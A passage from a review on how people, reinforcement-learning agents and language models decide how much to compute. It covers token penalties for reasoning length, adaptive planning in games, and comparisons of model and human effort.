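The last comparison used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Participants had learned a loop of nine objects that differed in colour and category. They then received offers such as "start at the taxi, earn points for animals, stop at something red". Each matching object on the path earned 2 points and every other object lost 1, so a path with one animal and one other object was worth 1 point and the person should accept.

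Suppose the lion comes right after the taxi in the loop. Someone who starts at the taxi and imagines the path step by step reaches the lion one step later than someone who starts at the lion. The first person's brain activity should therefore resemble the second's, but with a delay. Vikbladh, Russek and Burgess found this delay in participants whose choices suggested they were planning.

The network queried the next object in the loop 97% of the time, and its hidden states showed the same delay. But almost any program that goes through the loop one object at a time and tracks its position would show that delay. The researchers also helped the network learn to follow the loop by penalizing it for simulating objects that were not on the path, a penalty they gradually removed over the first quarter of training.

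### Is looking the same as thinking?

In several of these tasks, the researchers treat a glance as a computation. A critic could object that looking gathers information from the world, whereas thinking works on information the person already has.

Chen and colleagues reply that people recognise a familiar snack far faster than they choose one, so they don't need to keep looking back and forth to identify the snacks. Gaze follows similar patterns when the snacks are no longer visible and people look at where they had been. The model also worked for the loop of objects, which had nothing on the screen to look up. Chen and colleagues concede that gathering information plays a large part in the planning task, but argue that people must also have been adding up points along each path, because the totals predicted where they looked next.

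The reply is convincing for the snacks but weaker for the planning task. Adding up points is thinking, but the model penalizes queries, and in that task a query represents a look at the screen. The researchers also suggest that looking and recalling have similar functions because one module can represent both. This is weak evidence, since the module returns an answer in the same way whether the answer comes from looking or recalling.

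Similar activity in a brain and a network is also limited evidence that the two work alike. Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained networks could have states that mapped well onto a Bayesian agent's. Anything that solves the snack task well has to keep track of how good each snack seems, so it will contain signals that look like values. The comparisons show that one ordinary recurrent network can learn to store beliefs and choose computations without anyone writing either into it, but not that the prefrontal cortex learned to do this by weighing reward against a penalty for thinking. A stronger test would increase that penalty for the monkeys and check whether the switching in their brains changed by the amount the network predicts.

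### Agents that learn to economise

Engineers have a more practical reason to vary computation, because it uses energy and time. They also don't need the agent to resemble a person, and can judge it by whether it does better than one with a fixed budget.

Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, trained agents on 46 Atari video games. An ordinary agent makes 12 decisions a second. Theirs chose both an action and how long to repeat it, up to eight times as long as usual, and lost some reward for every decision. The researchers set this penalty to the average reward per decision of a fully trained ordinary agent, so an agent that played the same way would have earned a net reward of about zero.

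The new agents made 3.6 decisions a second on average and still scored higher on 75% of the games. In Pong, they decided more often just before the ball reached their paddle and less often once it was on its way back. In Breakout, they decided more often as the ball sped up.

Both kinds of agent trained for the same number of decisions, so the one that decided less often saw more of each game, which might explain its higher scores. Orenstein and colleagues doubt this, because the games with the lowest decision rates weren't the ones with the largest gains. These agents control how often they decide, but they don't simulate anything, and each decision takes the same amount of computation.

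In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) gave an agent a choice between reacting immediately and making a short, medium or long plan. The agent's fast reactions were good on only half of the training tasks, while its planner worked everywhere. Each action took one unit of time, and each step of a plan took another half unit to work out. A ten-step plan therefore took 15 units, so it was worthwhile if the agent would otherwise have needed more than 15 reactive steps to get as far.

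The agent received a measure of uncertainty from four copies of the reactive network to help it judge when to trust its reactions. It had to reach a goal in five environments, and the table shows the average time it took.

| Environment | Best fixed strategy | Learned choice | Time saved | Share of decisions that were reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 44.7 | 24.3 | 46% | 44% |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 27.2 | 25.1 | 8% | 24% |
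| Moving a robot arm | 30.0 | 12.2 | 59% | 77% |
| Maze | 24.5 | 19.3 | 21% | 51% |
| Navigating around obstacles | 41.2 | 39.6 | 4% | 20% |

The savings varied so much because a fixed strategy was nearly good enough in some environments. When navigating around obstacles, for example, an agent that always made short plans took only slightly longer.

When the penalty for planning increased, the agent made fewer plans but kept roughly the same mix of lengths. Labiosa and Hanna take this to mean that it had learned when to plan but not how long. Their other results suggest that it had also learned something about length. The agent made only long plans when pushing boxes and only short ones when navigating around obstacles. When the researchers made the results of its actions less predictable, long plans fell from about 20% of its choices to 5%.

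In another experiment, they used the planner's solutions to train the agent's reactions. As the reactions improved, the agent planned less and eventually stopped planning altogether. Jensen and colleagues saw a milder effect, with their maze network running fewer rollouts as it trained.

### When the world doesn't wait

In most of these experiments, researchers had to decide how much to penalize the agent for each computation, the same difficulty Hay and colleagues had with their Go program. Researchers don't need to set a penalty if the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks, because the agent then loses whatever it could have done in that time.

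*Engagement Process* (2026) describes what happens when training ignores the time an agent spends thinking. Agents could think at five depths before acting, and deeper thought was slower but more accurate. An agent trained as if thinking took no time chose the deepest level in over 93% of episodes. When it was then tested with time passing, it missed the deadline in 79% of episodes. An agent trained with time passing used the deepest level 21.2% of the time and never missed a deadline.

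In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) studied harder games. Their planner searches through possible future moves, and a small network, the gate, sets how long each search lasts. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate can choose between one and four frames of the game. During a longer search, a fast network keeps playing, and the search takes that network's moves into account. In timed versions of the board games Hex and Go, the board stays still during a search but the player's clock runs down.

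| Game | Score with the best fixed budget | Score with the learned budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, the planner ran 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate chose. The agent did better there by dividing the same amount of computation differently, into quick and slow decisions.

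Greater danger didn't always lead to more planning. In Tetris, the gate selected an immediate move when the board was almost empty and longer searches when the pieces were stacked about 12 rows high, where exact placement matters more. In Pac-Man, it selected an immediate move when a ghost was close and planned furthest ahead when the ghosts were far away. A mistake is harmful when the stack is high or a ghost is close, but with a ghost close by, delay is harmful too, as it was in the urgent cases in Horvitz's intensive care example.

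The gate decides how long to think in one pass through a small network, which is far quicker than a search. The method also worked when the researchers ran the game and the planner on separate chips, so that the game continued during the search. However, the method requires a perfect simulator of the game, and the researchers chose the possible search lengths by hand.

Language models can also learn to ration their planning. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) describes agents that lose reward for the text they write while planning. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept moving while it reasoned. They measured time in tokens, the short pieces of text a language model writes one at a time.

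Training started with a slow game and gradually sped it up. The model also received each change in the game while it was still reasoning, so it could revise a plan that no longer made sense. On average, it earned 33% more reward than the best agent without real-time reasoning training, and 55% more on versions of the games that it hadn't been trained on.

The researchers also distinguished failures caused by wrong actions from those caused by acting too late. The table shows results for an unfamiliar version of Frogger at the highest speed, where the traffic moved after every 50 tokens.

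| How the model learned to reason | Failed by acting too late | Failed by acting wrongly | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waited for it | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With a fixed limit on reasoning per move | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| In a moving game, with no fixed limit | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

A fixed limit prevented delays but forced the model to act before it had worked out what to do. The model without a fixed limit still sometimes delayed or acted too soon, but it won far more often. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in simple two-dimensional games. Their training also depends on slowing the game down at the start, which is impossible with real traffic.

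## Language models trained to choose how long to reason, since 2024

The language model that played Frogger had to decide quickly because the traffic kept moving while it reasoned. Most questions people ask language models don't change while the model reasons, so a model answering a maths question loses nothing by writing another thousand tokens first, unless its training penalizes the extra tokens.

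### Tokens as computations

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer. Each token takes one pass through the network and then becomes part of the input for the next pass. A token can change the model's eventual answer without changing anything in the outside world, so it counts as a computation. The number of tokens roughly measures how much computing the model has done.

The slow learning is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and the fast adaptation to each new problem happens in the chain of thought.

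De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, put a version of Russell and Wefald's value of computation into the reward. For a chain of thought z,

reward(z) = ln p(right answer | question, z) − ln p(right answer | question) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, with or without the chain, and γ is the penalty per token.

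In a hypothetical example, the penalty is 0.01 per token, and without thinking, the model gives the right answer a probability of 20%. A chain of 100 tokens that raises this to 90% gets a reward of 1.50 − 1 = 0.50. A chain of 40 tokens that raises it to 70% gets 1.25 − 0.40 = 0.85, so the shorter chain gets the higher reward although it is less reliable. If the model starts at 90%, a chain of 100 tokens that raises this to 99% gets about −0.90.

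The researchers had the model write four chains for each question. They kept the chains whose reward was above the average for that question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process five times. The second term of the reward is the same for all four chains, so it cancels when they are compared. The method therefore selects the better chains for each question without checking whether any of them is better than answering without one.

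It still saved a lot of computation. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 146 tokens per question, compared with 215 after training on correct chains of any length. Accuracy was 63.5% and 61.9%, respectively, a difference within the margin of error. The savings also depended on the question, with a smaller model's chains up to 50% shorter on questions it could answer without reasoning than on the rest.

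### One minus a price per token

Later researchers mostly use a simpler reward, in which a correct response earns 1 − γ × (number of tokens) and a wrong one earns 0. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, found two faults in this reward.

The first fault comes from how training uses the reward. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and training encourages a response by the amount its reward exceeds the group's average. If a share p of the responses are correct, with an average length of L tokens, then a correct response of length l gets

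encouragement = (1 − p) − γ (l − pL)

The formula compares a response's length l with pL, where p is the fraction of responses that are correct and L is the usual length of a correct response. A fair comparison would use L itself, which is much larger than pL when few responses are correct. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, both take 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Although the two are the same length, each gets an encouragement of 0.45 instead of the 0.75 it would get with no penalty.

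The size of this effect depends on the rest of the training procedure. The standard algorithm also divides each encouragement by the spread of the group's rewards. In this example, the penalty shrinks that spread in the same proportion as the encouragement, so the division fully cancels the reduction.

The second fault is that the same per-token penalty can't suit every question. At 0.0001 per token, a hard proof that needs 8,000 tokens gets a reward of only 0.2, while a 400-token answer to an easy question gets 0.96, and shortening it would add little.

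The reward also barely penalizes extra tokens on questions that the model will probably get wrong. A wrong response earns 0 however long it is, so the expected penalty per token is γ multiplied by the chance that the response will be correct.

Peng and colleagues instead compare lengths only among correct responses, and weaken the penalty on questions the model often gets wrong. The table shows accuracy and average response length for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

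| Penalty in training | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1%, 1,921 tokens | 25.0%, 11,202 tokens |
| Fixed price | 76.1%, 421 tokens | 23.3%, 10,160 tokens |
| Adjusted to difficulty | 85.0%, 1,211 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |

The adjusted penalty clearly did better than the fixed one, but the results don't fit the explanation very well. A fixed penalty should be too lenient on easy questions, but it shortened the easy answers by 78% and did most of its damage there. The researchers had trained the models only on competition questions, so the model with the fixed penalty may have learned to give short answers on those and then done the same on school maths. The gain on the competition questions is also small, since 1.5 percentage points on the 30-question AIME is less than half a question.

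### Choosing a mode before starting

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model of the same size to pick a mode of reasoning with the first token of its response. The modes are NoThink, Short and Long, and the reward for a correct answer depends on both the mode and the length:

| Tokens after the choice | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
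| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

NoThink gives the highest reward for answers of up to about 800 tokens, and Short for those of up to about 3,000. During training, answers that came after 1,024 tokens in NoThink or 3,000 in Short also counted as wrong. The model therefore had to predict how much reasoning a question would need before starting to reason, much as people in the sorting experiment chose a method by looking at the list.

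Such choices are hard to train because they reinforce themselves. If one mode does slightly better early on, the model picks it more often, training strengthens it further, and the model stops using the others. The researchers prevented this by forcing the model to try every mode at first and then encouraging it to use all three.

On 500 competition-style maths problems, training cut the model's average output by 41%, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and lowered its accuracy from 0.796 to 0.782. This trade is worthwhile if saving 1,000 tokens per problem matters more than losing 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Models trained to use a single mode needed 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy.

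The model mostly used NoThink on the easiest problems and Long on the hardest. Without further training, it used 76% fewer tokens on school maths and 12% fewer on AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning.

An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and using more tokens didn't turn failures into correct solutions. Because a longer budget didn't help on any problem, the model had nothing to learn about when to use one, and it always ended up with a single mode.

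The successful version is still less flexible than a metalevel decision process, in which the agent decides after every computation whether to continue. The model chooses its reasoning length at the start, when it has the least information about the problem. The results also come from one small model trained only on maths.

### Where length makes a difference

Several of these methods assume that harder questions should get more tokens. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested this on three Qwen3 models. Response length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model got right more than 75% of the time or less than 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as a typical correct one, and fell when it was much shorter or longer.

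The value of computation would predict this pattern, but part of the pattern comes from how the researchers measured length. They expressed each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question, so correct responses were bound to cluster in the middle of the scale.

Their training experiments are more informative because they changed how much the models wrote. When they rewarded brevity, one model wrote less on questions of every difficulty and became more accurate on many questions it had previously answered correctly 25% to 50% of the time. Extra reasoning had apparently caused some of its errors.

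With longer training, a second model that was also rewarded for brevity first wrote shorter responses and later wrote longer ones, mainly because its wrong responses grew. He and colleagues suspect that the reward for brevity had damaged its ability to finish a solution. When they rewarded length instead, a growing share of the extra tokens was repetition.

Their own method sorts the responses to each question by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. It then rewards responses for being shorter or longer, depending on which half was more accurate. One model wrote 37% fewer tokens than before training, and accuracy on a recent maths competition was up to 4 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

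The comparison must be noisy in small groups. With eight responses, each correct half the time whatever its length, the two halves would differ in accuracy 73% of the time by chance. The method also doesn't penalize token use, so it optimizes length for accuracy alone rather than for the best tradeoff between accuracy and tokens used. If all the responses to an easy question are correct, it does nothing to shorten them.

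*Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that the reasoning length at which a model is most accurate increases with the number of successive changes the model must track, but not with the number of possible situations in the task.

### Agents that decide what to work on

A language model working as an agent may call itself or other models hundreds of times on one problem. It then has to decide what to work on as well as how long to reason. An agent with a nearly complete proof, for instance, could check the weakest step, ask for a second opinion or start again.

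*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) gives these decisions to a separate controller. The controller reviews the findings so far, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and passes the chosen job to "workers" with the documents they need. The controller's own calls count against the same budget as the workers' calls.

On ProgramBench, where agents have to reconstruct whole programs, this system passed 71.5% of the tests on average with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, passed 58.0% with the same model. An agent that had the same workers but chose each step in a single call passed 63.7%, so the new form of control accounts for about 8 of the 13.5 points gained over Codex, and other differences between the two systems account for the rest. With Opus 4.8, the system beat Anthropic's own coding agent by only 1.7 points.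 On three other benchmarks, the controller added about 4 points on average.

The extra deliberation could hurt when the budget was small, as the regress objection would suggest. With larger budgets, the system kept improving after the simpler agent had levelled off. But the budget counted calls, which vary in length, so the two systems may not have used the same number of tokens. The experiment also can't show which part of the controller helped.

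The controller follows written instructions to estimate in words what a computation is worth. It makes each estimate afresh, and wasn't taught these values in training. It therefore does its metareasoning during the task, whereas Kassenaar and colleagues' model learned which mode to choose over many earlier problems.

### Settings for the user

Commercial developers let users influence how long a model reasons. Laurent (2026), in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek bill reasoning tokens at the same rate as visible text. OpenAI offers a setting for reasoning effort. Anthropic is replacing its token budget with an adaptive effort setting on its newest models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 lets users set a budget.

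Effort settings can greatly change how much a model costs to run. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that in one experiment with automated choices, compared with minimal effort, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort and about 100 times as much at medium. Models also vary their reasoning within a setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much when one option was preselected as when none was. So the user sets a general level of effort, and the model's training determines how it divides tokens between questions.

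### Tokens and seconds

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, compares the effort that people and reasoning models put into the same seven kinds of problem. The researchers timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a model's speed depends on its hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic was the least demanding kind for both, and puzzles with coloured grids the most.

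Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, cite correlations for DeepSeek-R1 that averaged 0.57 across problems of the same kind. The correlation across the averages for each kind was 0.97, which is striking but rests on only seven data points.

A correlation doesn't show that reasoning tokens help a model answer correctly. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned, including a condition with no reasoning, and found that accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, which take people longer. The researchers suggest that models write more on hard problems because the training examples for hard problems were longer.

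Hu and Wang ran the same model and a smaller one at three levels of effort. The average correlation with human times hardly changed, from about 0.52 at low effort to 0.51 at medium and high. In a larger set of sums, harder ones took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, which suggests that the models don't write a standard amount for every problem. Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting acts as a ceiling, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens.

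The unchanged match is weak evidence for a ceiling. The setting hardly changed the number of tokens, least of all in arithmetic, so it was unlikely to disturb the match. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. Even a setting that worked perfectly could have given the same result. If high effort doubled the tokens on every problem, the proportions between problems would stay the same, and so would the correlation, which Hu and Wang calculated from logarithms. The steady token counts are better evidence for a ceiling, but GPT-5's token counts show that they don't stay steady in every model.

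### When to give up

People and models can find the same problems hard but respond differently to the difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On coloured-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

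Some people seem to have given up early. The quickest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than their successful attempts of similar length.

The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning but less clear for a third task, where successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task. Wang's data also contain only one attempt per model at each problem, so they can't be used to compare a model's attempts at the same problem. By contrast, He and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly, and also found that unusually long responses were less accurate on partly solvable questions.

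A model that reasons longer when it fails than when it succeeds may be following the best policy rather than wasting effort. Suppose an agent can't solve half of its problems. On the others, each step of reasoning has a one in five chance of finding the answer, which the agent recognises immediately. A right answer adds 1 to the agent's reward, and each step subtracts 0.05. Every failed step makes it more likely that the problem is impossible. After five of them, the chance that the next will succeed drops just below one in twenty, so the agent should give up. Its failures therefore all last five steps, while its successes average about 2.6.

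The training reward determines when an agent should give up. If the agent earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for steps, it should never give up. If steps are penalized only when the answer is right, as in the common reward, it should continue for up to 19 steps, because even a late success earns something and a failure loses nothing. People lose time whether or not they succeed. This difference alone could make models persist where people stop, though Wang points out that models may also estimate a larger benefit from further reasoning than people do. Penalizing steps in failed attempts as well may not be a simple fix, since He and colleagues' reward for brevity did so and the wrong responses eventually grew longer.

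### Adapting without a price

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that models can become resource-rational without any penalty for computation. They gave models the results of several trials and asked them to find which two variables determined the outcome. One strategy is to test each pair of variables against all the trials. The other is to go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that don't fit, which requires keeping track of every remaining pair.

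With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number grew, they shifted towards elimination, which can then rule out many pairs at once. They shifted less, or hardly at all, when the type of rule made elimination slow. They also wrote more for larger problems. Hu and colleagues see this as weighing the benefit of a strategy against the computation it requires, and note that nothing in the models' training had penalized computation.

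The shift between strategies is evidence that the models adapt, but their longer reasoning on larger problems doesn't show that they economize on computation. Three variables form 3 pairs and sixteen form 120, so any program that checks every pair writes more when there are more variables. The reasoning models were almost always right, so their results don't show them giving up accuracy to save tokens. Hu and colleagues themselves suggest that the models instead write more because they can't otherwise keep track of so many possibilities.

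### What rational spending would require

The studies of how long people take, of failures and of strategies each test something different. A model can write more for harder problems and still write ten times too much for all of them. It can also switch to a better strategy but keep writing after it finds the answer. Resembling people doesn't show that a model reasons well either, because people in the experiments with gambles and webs often thought too little, too much or in the wrong order.

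A direct test needs to measure how extra tokens affect accuracy. Wang proposes asking the same model the same question many times with randomly chosen token limits, and recording how often it answers correctly at each limit. The table uses invented results to show how a penalty per token would turn these measurements into a standard for how long the model should reason.

| Token limit | Chance of a right answer | Net, if 1,000 tokens cost 5 points | Net, if 1,000 tokens cost 1 point |
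|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 65 | 69 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 70 | 78 |
| 4,000 | 84% | 64 | 80 |
| 8,000 | 85% | 45 | 77 |

The best limit is 2,000 tokens at the higher price and 4,000 at the lower one. As with the hidden cost of a click, the stronger test is to change the price and see whether the length of the model's reasoning changes by the right amount and on the right questions.

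Models waste some tokens however computation is weighed against accuracy. In *Reasoning Theater*, researchers at the AI company Goodfire trained small programs to read a model's answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. They report that stopping the model once the answer was clear saved up to 68% of the tokens with very little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which 30% to 60% of the steps in several models' reasoning had almost no effect on their answers. Models can also divide their effort badly between questions. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the result, although it was less accurate on the two-step task.

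Vankov and colleagues' experiment is already a rough version of the test with token limits. In the five tasks where accuracy barely changed, a model penalized for each reasoning token should have written almost none, unless it was doing the same reasoning in its visible answer.
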